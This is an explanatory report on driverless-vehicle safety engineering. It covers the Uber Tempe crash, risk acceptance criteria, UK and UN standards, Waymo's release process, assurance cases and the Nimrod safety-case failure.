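On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's developmental automated driving system (ADS) was driving the modified Volvo SUV, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the vehicle's data.

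The automated driving system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 107 metres away and travelling at 71 km/h. The system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not on the SUV's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
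| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the ADS plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane; the ADS recognises an emergency but suppresses braking |
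| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounds as the ADS begins a plan to slow gradually |

The changing labels did so much damage because each time an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but without that history, the software treated her as stationary or assumed that she would follow the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle typically would. A correct label might not have been enough either, because the software did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, though it could sometimes predict a crossing if it tracked someone continuously as a pedestrian.

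The SUV had room to stop. It was about 74 metres away 3.9 seconds before impact, and it needed about 42 metres to stop within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the ADS could brake.

Once the ADS recognised the emergency, Uber's rules for emergencies delayed and limited its braking. Uber feared that false alarms would make its vehicles brake hard unnecessarily, so if avoiding a crash needed very hard braking, the ADS waited one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when that second began. If the ADS could no longer avoid the crash after the delay, it would only slow gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe. The SUV was travelling at about 63 km/h when the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before it hit Herzberg.

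The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's ADS was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have performed worse, but a separate track test with a dummy and a bicycle also showed that it would avoid the crash or slow the car significantly.

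### Malfunction, insufficiency or management?

The causes did not include a malfunction. The ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical problem that contributed.

The system's failure to recognise a woman with a bicycle was a performance insufficiency. The software also discarded her tracking history, did not assign her the goal of crossing, and followed a rule against braking hard to soften an unavoidable crash. These are better described as insufficiencies of specification, because the software did what its designers had decided it should do. The triggering condition was not unusual. Uber's test vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks. Uber trained its operators for such encounters. In the terms of ISO 21448, this was a known hazardous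 scenario that the company had left to the operator.

The operator was watching a television programme on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads, and the NTSB determined that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. ISO 21448 treats inattention by the person supervising the system as foreseeable misuse, and counts the system's inability to detect it as itself an insufficiency.

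Management could have dealt with that too. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. About five months before the crash, it cut the number of operators in each vehicle from two to one. A camera recorded the operator, but supervisors checked the footage infrequently, usually after someone had reported a problem. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB listed poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

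The technical insufficiencies are therefore partly management failures. Any system in development has limits, and the NTSB criticized Uber for not managing the risk from limits it should have anticipated. After the crash, Uber kept the tracking history, allowed for people crossing anywhere, removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This suggests that the design choices mattered a great deal, although Uber was testing the new software on a crash it had already studied.

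### A regulator adopts the term

On 8 July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern of interference with first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) called the inability to detect such situations and respond appropriately a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases".

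The problems described in the letter fit ISO 21448, though the letter doesn't cite it. A taxi that fails to detect a flare has a performance insufficiency. If it detects the flare but stops in front of the fire engine because nobody specified what it should do next, the specification is insufficient. In either case, the company can't answer the complaint by showing that its equipment was working properly.

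One phrase in the letter supports only limited conclusions. NHTSA's press release about the letter, *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, quotes key excerpts but omits that sentence. Fischer (2026) notes in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that the letter is a call to action, not a binding rule. The letter names no company and sets no performance standard, though it asks developers to bring solutions to meetings and warns of enforcement. According to Fischer, a bill introduced in Congress soon afterwards would go further by requiring a 24-hour hotline for responders, letting authorities order vehicles out of an emergency area within two minutes, and giving NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards.

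### Is this a separate discipline?

Some engineers argue that functional safety, properly understood, already covers inadequate specifications, because a bad specification is a systematic fault. Bad specifications were the most common main cause in the British study of control-system incidents. In these engineers' view, ISO 26262 defined functional safety too narrowly by tying it to malfunctions, which created the gap that ISO 21448 fills.

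ISO accepts that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but it defends a separate standard by arguing that they need different measures, which complement those in ISO 26262. In his work for the University of York, Burton similarly treats insufficiencies as a separate hazard class. He would give each class its own safety argument because the evidence and the tolerable level of risk can differ between classes.

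There is a strong case for separate methods, because verification can find a coding fault but only validation can reveal that the specification itself is wrong. Uber's reviewers could have traced every line of the tracking code to a requirement, and the software would still have discarded Herzberg's earlier positions because the requirement was wrong.

Separate methods may not need separate standards or teams, and when teams are separate, both can miss a hazard. Suppose a windscreen slightly blurs the camera's image but stays within its tolerance, while the perception team has assumed a sharp image. The hardware engineers see no fault, and the perception engineers see no insufficiency. Troubitsyna and colleagues call SOTIF "notoriously ambiguous" for assessing machine learning, which makes it harder to agree on who is responsible for what. ISO/PAS 8800 still distinguishes malfunctions from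 insufficiencies but covers both in one document for AI components, so one team can at least examine them together.

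## Where is the line for "safe enough" drawn?

Suppose the taxi company improves its perception software and keeps its cars off wet roads when the sun is low. Engineers and regulators can judge the remaining risk against several acceptance criteria, and a fleet can meet one and fail another.

### Criteria from older industries

Britain's main criterion is that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, as Koopman and Widen (2024) note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. A company must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. For a single measure, engineers can write the test as

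*C* ≤ *D* × *B*

where *C* is the cost of the measure, *B* is the value in money of the harm it prevents, and *D* is a factor above 1 that favours safety. If the inequality holds, the company has to adopt the measure. As an invented example, suppose that fitting a second lidar to every taxi costs £10 million and prevents two deaths, each valued at £2 million. The cost is 2.5 times the benefit, so the company must fit the lidar if *D* is 3 but not if *D* is 2. The law sets no fixed value for *D*. Britain's Health and Safety Executive adds rough outer limits for members of the public. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

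French railway engineers use GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"), which requires a new system to carry no more total risk than an equivalent existing one. A new metro line may therefore have more accidents of one type if it has fewer of another.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM), a third railway criterion, doesn't depend on an existing system. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group in developed countries, that of children aged 5 to 15, which the European railway standard EN 50126 lists as 2 per 10,000 a year. A new technical system may add at most 5% to this rate, or one death per 100,000 people a year. US road traffic far exceeds that limit, with about 40,000 deaths a year in a population of about 340 million, or roughly 12 per 100,000. If driverless cars replaced all US traffic, they would have to cut deaths by more than 90% to meet MEM,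 whereas any reduction would satisfy GAMAB.

### Criteria for cars

Positive risk balance resembles GAMAB, with human drivers as the existing system. A German government ethics commission proposed in 2017 that the state should license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving. Companies usually state the balance in deaths per distance driven. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting major and minor injuries, and perhaps property damage.

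The car standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Like the general definition of tolerable risk, the ISO 26262 definition of "unreasonable" that Koopman and Widen quote appeals to society's values. It contains no threshold. *Risk Management Core* uses acceptance criteria to define an unreasonable level of risk, so a company that promises to avoid unreasonable risk still has to choose a criterion.

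US regulators interpret the term more practically, by considering how useful the product is, how likely and how serious the harm is, and whether a safer design was feasible. In practice, Koopman and Widen write, NHTSA looks for a specific dangerous behaviour or defect and seeks a recall. It has not historically judged a vehicle by its overall crash rate. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. The fleet would fail positive risk balance, and the roads could become much more dangerous, but NHTSA might find no identifiable defect that would justify a recall.

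### Fewer deaths overall, more pedestrian deaths

The opposite can happen too. Koopman and Widen imagine that automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 deaths over some distance. In the US, where Koopman puts pedestrian deaths in 2022 at 7,522, about 19 of the 100 would be pedestrians.

| Deaths over the same distance | Human drivers | Driverless fleet | Change |
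|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 19 | 38 | +100% |
| Everyone else | 81 | 12 | −85% |
| Total | 100 | 50 | −50% |

This fleet easily passes GAMAB and positive risk balance, because both compare totals. It fails any criterion that protects each group separately. For example, a 2020 European Commission ethics report recommends that no category of road user should face more risk. Under ALARP, the result depends on whether the company could protect pedestrians better at a reasonable cost, which it probably could, since its cars already protect everyone else well.

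### Which human driver?

Any comparison with human drivers also depends on which drivers are used. The average driver is the easiest benchmark to calculate, but the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose, for illustration, that impaired drivers cover 2% of all miles driven and crash 16 times as often per mile as unimpaired drivers. If the unimpaired crash rate is 1, the average is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 16, or 1.3. A fleet that matched the average driver would therefore crash 30% more often per mile than unimpaired drivers do.

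A fair comparison between automated and human driving also needs similar roads and cars. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on its safest. A fleet that stayed on the safest roads could therefore look better than the state's average driver while being worse than humans on the same roads. They also warn of a "risk subsidy", in which a car's other safety features hide the faults of its computer driver. If a new car's automatic emergency braking cuts crashes by 20%, its computer driver could cause enough extra crashes to cancel half of that improvement, and the car would still look safer than older cars. In one analysis they cite, early adopters of a driver-assistance feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off, after adjustment.

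A stricter benchmark compares the system only with unimpaired drivers. This benchmark is hard to calculate because crash records don't reliably show who was distracted or how far attentive drivers travelled without crashing.

Developers can avoid this problem by modelling an attentive driver. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, uses a model called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". When another road user creates a danger, engineers calculate how the modelled driver would respond and compare that with the ADS's response. This standard is higher than the average driver's because the modelled driver is never drunk or looking away.

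Koopman objects that the model covers only responses made after the danger becomes visible, while good drivers often slow down before that. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked bus 15 metres ahead. An attentive driver travelling at 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time and brakes that barely meet the legal minimum, would hit the child at about 48 km/h. If the same driver had already slowed to 30 km/h because children were nearby, the car would stop with about a metre to spare. A taxi that matched the driver's response at 50 km/h would meet the benchmark but still hit the child.

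### The "competent and careful" driver in UN rules

The new UN rules require an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). This driver is a general concept in the rules, which specify no crash rate or reaction time.

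Manufacturers have to supply the detail. A British proposal of 31 May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept, allowing for national differences. A manufacturer might use a reference driver, such as NIEON, and show that its ADS does at least as well in the same scenarios. Or it might list the behaviours expected of a good driver, such as slowing near a crossing with a blocked view, and show that its ADS has them. A related proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers combine approaches, with no presumption that any one is better than the others.

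This flexibility is reasonable while there is no agreed method, but it lets two companies meet the same standard by comparing their cars with very different drivers. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority has chosen a demanding comparison with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Another authority may accept a less skilled driver. Where the line falls therefore depends a lot on how closely authorities question each manufacturer's explanation when they approve a vehicle.

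### Britain's draft principles

Britain has been more specific about the human driver used for comparison. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to prepare a Statement of Safety Principles, which aims to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out a draft, published on 17 June 2026. The transport secretary would need to have particular regard to the principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and report every year on how well authorised vehicles meet them.

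Most of the ten principles describe behaviour. Vehicles should obey traffic law, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and weather, behave predictably, and interact safely with other road users and the emergency services. They should also operate only within their design limits, suit the places where they drive, and improve road safety "for all".

The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent drivers. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this unambitious for machines that never get tired. The UK government replies that the standard is already above that of the average driver, and that nobody has defined a higher one that authorities could measure. Going beyond the UN rules could also delay vehicles that would make roads safer.

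The draft has no numerical target either, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions. British trials are too small to show whether a fleet has met one, and risk varies so much between roads that a fair benchmark is hard to set. Crash statistics also arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft says any comparison with human drivers should be with unimpaired, undistracted, rule-following drivers in similar places and circumstances.

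Instead of setting a number, the government assumes that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers. This is plausible but unproven. Newly qualified drivers have shown an examiner most of the right behaviours, yet young drivers still have more crashes than older ones. The annual reports could reveal a similar gap between behaviour and safety in these vehicles, but only after they are on the road.

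Under the draft, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". A fleet that doubled pedestrian deaths would surely fail, but one that raised them by 2% while greatly reducing other deaths might pass. However, the consultation also says that improvements should not come at any group's expense, which would count against the second fleet.

The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the law firm CMS puts full implementation of the Act in the second half of 2027. In its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), the transport technology industry body ITS UK supports the draft but asks for clearer definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

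### Should driverless cars wait until they are nearly perfect?

Delaying driverless cars can lead to more deaths, because human drivers go on killing people in the meantime. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built at RAND, a US research institute, to estimate the effect of delay. In one scenario, driverless cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average driver. They are about 90% safer by 2035 and account for 80% of the miles driven in the US after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved about 1.1 million lives. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

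Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios comparing earlier and later introduction of self-driving cars. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them, and in the near term in most. Cars introduced early start replacing human drivers sooner, and they improve faster because they gather more experience. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was the president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up, and stated that he had no influence on the work.

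Much of the difference between the two scenarios comes from the 20-year delay, so the comparison is a strong argument against waiting decades for perfection but a much weaker one against spending another year on a known problem. The model also assumes that the first cars are 10% safer. Regulators would first have to establish this, and RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to do so. Deaths are too rare for a small fleet's record to show a 10% improvement.

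Koopman and Widen agree that driverless cars should reduce total harm, but they deny that this is enough. One of their objections is that early deployment can transfer risk from passengers to pedestrians, or from future road users, who benefit from what companies learn, to those on the road now. A defender of early deployment can point to the table above, where banning the fleet would save 19 pedestrians but lead to 69 other deaths. However, a regulator could instead tell the company to improve its pedestrian detection first, or to keep its cars away from busy pavements. Few people would die because of a three-month wait for the fix, but the objection becomes much harder to defend if the fix takes ten years.

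Their second objection is that good statistics don't excuse negligence. A human driver with a spotless 40-year record who runs a red light and kills someone is still responsible for that death. Koopman and Widen want the law to judge computer drivers by the same standard and hold the manufacturer responsible. For isolated mistakes, courts can do this after deployment, so regulators need not delay approval. But a fleet repeats its mistakes in every car. Tesla, for example, had to recall a driving feature it had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A regulator has good reason to reject such a deliberate choice before anyone gets hurt, even if the fleet's overall record is good.

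Koopman and Widen also predict that the industry will lose the public's trust if it focuses narrowly on total deaths. Kalra largely concedes this. She told RAND that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and that the right threshold is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Surveys give only a rough idea of where. In a study that Koopman and Widen cite, people found autonomous cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly acceptable only if they were a hundred times as safe. In workshops for the British government, people moderately supported the "careful and competent" standard, and supported it more once they understood that it was above average. Neither result is good evidence of how people would react to an actual death.

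The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Koopman proposes minimum requirements, including no worse overall harm than human drivers, no substantial increase in risk to any identifiable group, good defensive driving and compliance with road rules. Once a fleet meets them all, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect. Kalra and Groves compared cars slightly safer than the average human driver with nearly perfect ones. Koopman's standard falls between the two, so their model doesn't show how many lives would be saved or lost by adopting it.

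### How Waymo approves a software release

Companies already have to decide whether a system is safe enough each time they release new software. Waymo (2025) observed that the industry had no consensus on how to make this decision, and published its own approach hoping others would use it. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for making it.

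| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from malfunctions, functional insufficiencies and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the checks attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to dangers that other road users create, compared with a benchmark such as NIEON |
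| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with adjusted human rates |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Performance in situations likely to cause serious injury |
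| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, ranked by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Risks from missing or inadequate requirements |
| Field safety | New problems that appear in service |

Waymo sets targets before each review. The expert responsible for each method then reports on the new release, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. The board can approve a release with limits, such as excluding dense fog, capping the fleet's total mileage, allowing fewer miles in a city with less familiar conditions, or introducing the software gradually while staff watch for surprises.

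The list addresses several of Koopman and Widen's objections. If a fleet halved total deaths but killed more pedestrians, it could do well on predicted collision risk, but the separate review of vulnerable road users should reveal the increase in pedestrian deaths. A taxi that blocked a fire engine without hitting anyone would count as impeded progress.

Koopman considers a fleet unacceptable if it misses any one requirement, whereas Waymo's decision makers form an overall judgement in which no criterion formally outranks the others or has an automatic veto. Favarò and colleagues write that single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past, but the published method does not guarantee that a missed pedestrian target would do so.

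Waymo does not publish the targets for its twelve criteria because it thinks industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Outsiders can see what Waymo examines but not how well a release must perform. The people who set the targets and approve the release all work for Waymo, which wants to deploy it, although a separate team within the company documents and challenges the process. That team writes the company's safety case, which has a branch for each criterion, arguing that the criterion is reasonable and that Waymo's methods can show whether a release meets it.

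## How does an assurance case connect evidence to a safety claim?

A safety case, such as Waymo's, has to explain why many test reports, calculations and audits together show that a vehicle is safe. Safety cases are a type of assurance case, which is a structured argument for any stated claim about a system in a stated context.

### From reactors to driverless cars

Safety cases began in Britain's nuclear industry. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) traces them to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, which led the government to set up new safety regulations.

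Safety cases spread to offshore oil after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) reports that the first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the regulations that followed in 1992 required an operator to show that it had adequate systems for managing safety and would reduce the risk of major accidents as far as reasonably practicable.

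Many safety cases were long documents that summarised other long documents, and *Safety Case Development* warns that the volume of detail can obscure the main argument. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, tried to make that argument explicit. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, describes how they drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on everyday reasoning. Safety cases became standard in British rail and defence. ISO 26262 later brought them to car electronics, and UL 4600 to autonomous vehicles in 2020.

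### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the taxi can stop from 50 km/h within 15 metres". Evidence is material that supports the claim, such as a report of brake tests. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Context specifies what the claim refers to, including the software version, the streets and the definition of "acceptable". An assumption is a claim that engineers take as true without supporting it.

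Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree with the main claim at the top. York's Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims "goals" and pieces of evidence "solutions". Engineers can add a "strategy" box to explain how lower goals support a higher one, and they put the context, assumptions and justifications in boxes at the side.

Adelard's notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), puts more weight on the steps between claims. Bloomfield and colleagues describe five kinds of step, or "blocks", which came from a study of real safety cases:

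- **Concretion** makes a vague claim precise.
- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts.
- **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing.
- **Calculation or proof** derives a value or result.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to evidence that directly supports it.

A side claim states what must be true for a step in the argument to be valid. For example, engineers who test one taxi and draw a conclusion about the whole fleet are using substitution. Their side claim is that the other taxis have the same sensors, software and brakes. Engineers who have to write this down are more likely to notice if half the fleet has an older camera.

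### A small case for the taxi

Suppose the taxi company claims that, within its ODD, the taxi yields to people on marked crossings with acceptable risk. The company defines "acceptable" with an acceptance criterion, then splits the claim into three subclaims.

| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Faults seldom stop the taxi from yielding | Hazard analysis, hardware failure rates, tests that cut one brake channel | The two brake channels don't share a cause of failure |
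| Insufficiency | When nothing is broken, the taxi recognises people in time and responds properly | Recorded encounters, simulations, track tests with dummies | The tests resemble the streets |
| Operation | The company keeps the taxi in the condition and surroundings that the other branches rely on | Maintenance records, weather logs, audits of dispatchers | Staff follow the procedures on busy days |

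The split needs a side claim that the three branches cover every important way the taxi could fail to yield. The slightly blurred windscreen could fall outside the first two branches, because neither the hardware team nor the perception team would flag it. The branches also have to share the allowable risk. If each one uses the whole allowance, the taxi could be three times as dangerous as the criterion permits, even though each branch meets the criterion on its own.

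### An inference that fails

The insufficiency branch includes a claim that, in at most one encounter in 50,000, the software recognises a person too late to stop. The company's evidence is a million recordings of people at crossings. The software was too late in 10 of them, or one in 100,000, which is half the claimed limit, so the claim appears to hold.

But the company made most of the recordings in daylight. In this invented example, only 2,000 were made at dusk, when a tenth of the taxi's real encounters happen.

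| Light | Recordings | Too late | Rate | Share of real encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 998,000 | 6 | 1 in 166,000 | 90% |
| Dusk | 2,000 | 4 | 1 in 500 | 10% |

Weighting each rate by its share of real encounters gives

0.9 × 6/998,000 + 0.1 × 4/2,000 ≈ 0.000205

or about one late recognition in 4,900 encounters. That is some 20 times worse than the test result and 10 times worse than the claim allows.

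The test report contains no errors, but the inference fails because it relies on an unstated side claim that the recordings have the same mix of conditions as the service. Another million daylight recordings would make the headline rate look better but would not fix the mismatch. The company could improve the software on dusk images and test it on many more of them, or keep the taxis off the road at dusk and narrow the claim to match.

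### York's recipes: SACE and AMLAS

A notation helps engineers write an argument down but doesn't tell them what to argue. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, provide a method for this. They assume that a company already has an ordinary safety process and describe what autonomy adds to it. Their eight stages come with argument patterns, which are reusable outlines that engineers fill in for their own system. Applied to the taxi, the stages might look like this:

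| Stage | Work for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Operating context | Describe the streets, weather and light, and which decisions the taxi makes itself |
| Hazardous scenarios | Find decisions that could hurt someone, such as ignoring a dark figure as a shadow |
| Safe operating concept | Set rules that prevent the harm, such as slowing when a parked van hides the kerb |
| Safety requirements | Make the rules specific, for example by requiring recognition within half a second |
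| Design | Justify that the chosen sensors, software and brakes can meet the requirements |
| Hazardous failures | Find dangerous failures of that design, such as losing the camera and lidar together |
| Out-of-context operation | Plan for conditions outside the ODD |
| Verification | Test the subsystems and the whole taxi against the requirements |

The pattern for the main claim splits it into safety inside the operating context and safety outside it. Suppose a company bans its taxis from driving in rain when the sun is low, but rain starts in low sun while a taxi is carrying a passenger. The safety case has to show that the taxi will recognise the change, handle the transition and follow a strategy that minimises risk, perhaps by slowing down and then stopping somewhere safe.

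SACE also marks points where engineers must give a separate argument for trusting something the main argument relies on, such as the list of hazardous scenarios. That list may be incomplete, so showing that the company has dealt with every scenario on it isn't enough.

AMLAS, or Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems, is York's companion method for components built with machine learning. Its six stages are scoping the component, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. For the taxi's pedestrian detector, engineers would use SACE to produce a requirement to recognise people in time. They would then use AMLAS to turn this into requirements for the model and its data, and would have to justify that the data suit the intended use. They should not be able to justify a set of a million recordings if only 2,000 are from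 dusk.

Neither method guarantees a safe taxi. SACE takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as an input, so a company with a lax acceptance criterion could follow all eight stages and produce a well-structured argument for a dangerous vehicle. SACE also covers only work done before deployment.

### Keeping the case current

A safety case that is correct at launch can later become wrong. The company might update its software, or a new late-night cinema might bring more people to the crossing at dusk. UL 4600 deals with such changes partly through safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that is evidence that the claim is false, and the company has to find out why and correct the vehicle, the argument or both.

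For the detector, one SPI could be the number of late recognitions per 50,000 encounters. Another could track an assumption, such as the share of encounters that happen at dusk. If that share rises from 10% to 20%, the rate of late recognitions in the example nearly doubles, even though the software hasn't changed. Both indicators can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt. The number of trips completed isn't an SPI unless a safety claim depends on it.

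Late recognitions are hard to count because a taxi that fails to detect someone may not record that anyone was there. An SPI that counts only the mistakes the taxi detects will look better as the taxi detects fewer of them. To find the missed cases, the company could have people check a random sample of the video, or run slower, more powerful software over it afterwards.

### What Aurora and Waymo have published

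Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published a safety case framework in 2021. The main claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- **Proficient:** the vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation.
- **Fail-safe:** it is acceptably safe when something breaks.
- **Continuously improving:** the company finds and resolves safety problems.
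- **Resilient:** the vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events.
- **Trustworthy:** the company itself deserves trust.

Waymo's approach, described in 2023, takes the absence of unreasonable risk as its main claim and groups hazards by where they arise. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's hardware and software, behavioural hazards from how it drives, and operational hazards from the running of the service. The twelve release criteria span these three categories. Waymo also checks the reasoning and evidence to assess how credible the case is.

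The two structures largely overlap. Aurora's fail-safe branch and Waymo's architectural layer both cover malfunctions, while Aurora's proficient branch and Waymo's behavioural layer both cover driving when nothing has broken. Aurora's gives more prominence to the company's conduct, with a whole branch for its trustworthiness. Waymo's connects more directly to the decision to release a particular software version.

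Outsiders can use these publications to check whether a company has left out a subject, such as misuse or remote support. They can't see the complete cases, which include the test results, the thresholds and the objections that engineers raised and dismissed. They would therefore miss the dusk error, because the published structure would include the claim about recognising pedestrians but not the evidence showing that the company had tested it mostly in daylight.

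### "Paper safety"

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a pipe heated to about 400 °C, in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a recent safety case with the conclusion that the aircraft was safe.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), described how this happened in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He says the military had outsourced the entire case to the aircraft's original manufacturers for several hundred thousand pounds. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. About 40% of the risks had not been closed or properly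 mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave thought that safety cases across the armed forces had produced a culture of "paper safety". He thought they were too long, gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones, and began by assuming that the equipment was safe. He had also seen GSN diagrams that were yards long, and he warned that complexity can give false comfort. Lord Cullen, whose report had brought safety cases to offshore oil, had already found in his investigation of the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that railway safety cases tended to become bureaucratic. One former inspector told him that audits checked paper trails instead of what was happening in practice.

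Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, sees a deeper problem in confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) limits the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe, and people asked to write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it. In *NYTimes* (2014), a thread on an engineers' mailing list, Leveson added that reviewers have the same bias and that regulators may lack the expertise to judge each argument separately. She prefers detailed rules based on past experience, and wrote in the same thread that engineers who follow a required process don't get to choose which information to show the regulator.

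Her diagnosis fits the Nimrod well, but her remedy is harder to apply to a driverless taxi. Detailed rules work best where experience has shown what the rules should be, and engineers have much less experience with driverless taxis than with boilers or brakes. Bias can also affect a required process, as when engineers describe the driving situation too narrowly and so assign a lower ASIL.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that they are for managing risk, not assuming safety. He also wanted them to be short, written in-house and shaped by the people who operate and maintain the equipment. The new name did not catch on widely, but British regulators took up his warnings. Safety case guides from the nuclear regulator, ONR, and the military aviation regulator, the MAA (*MASSC Issue 3*), include the failings of the Nimrod safety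 case among the pitfalls to avoid.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

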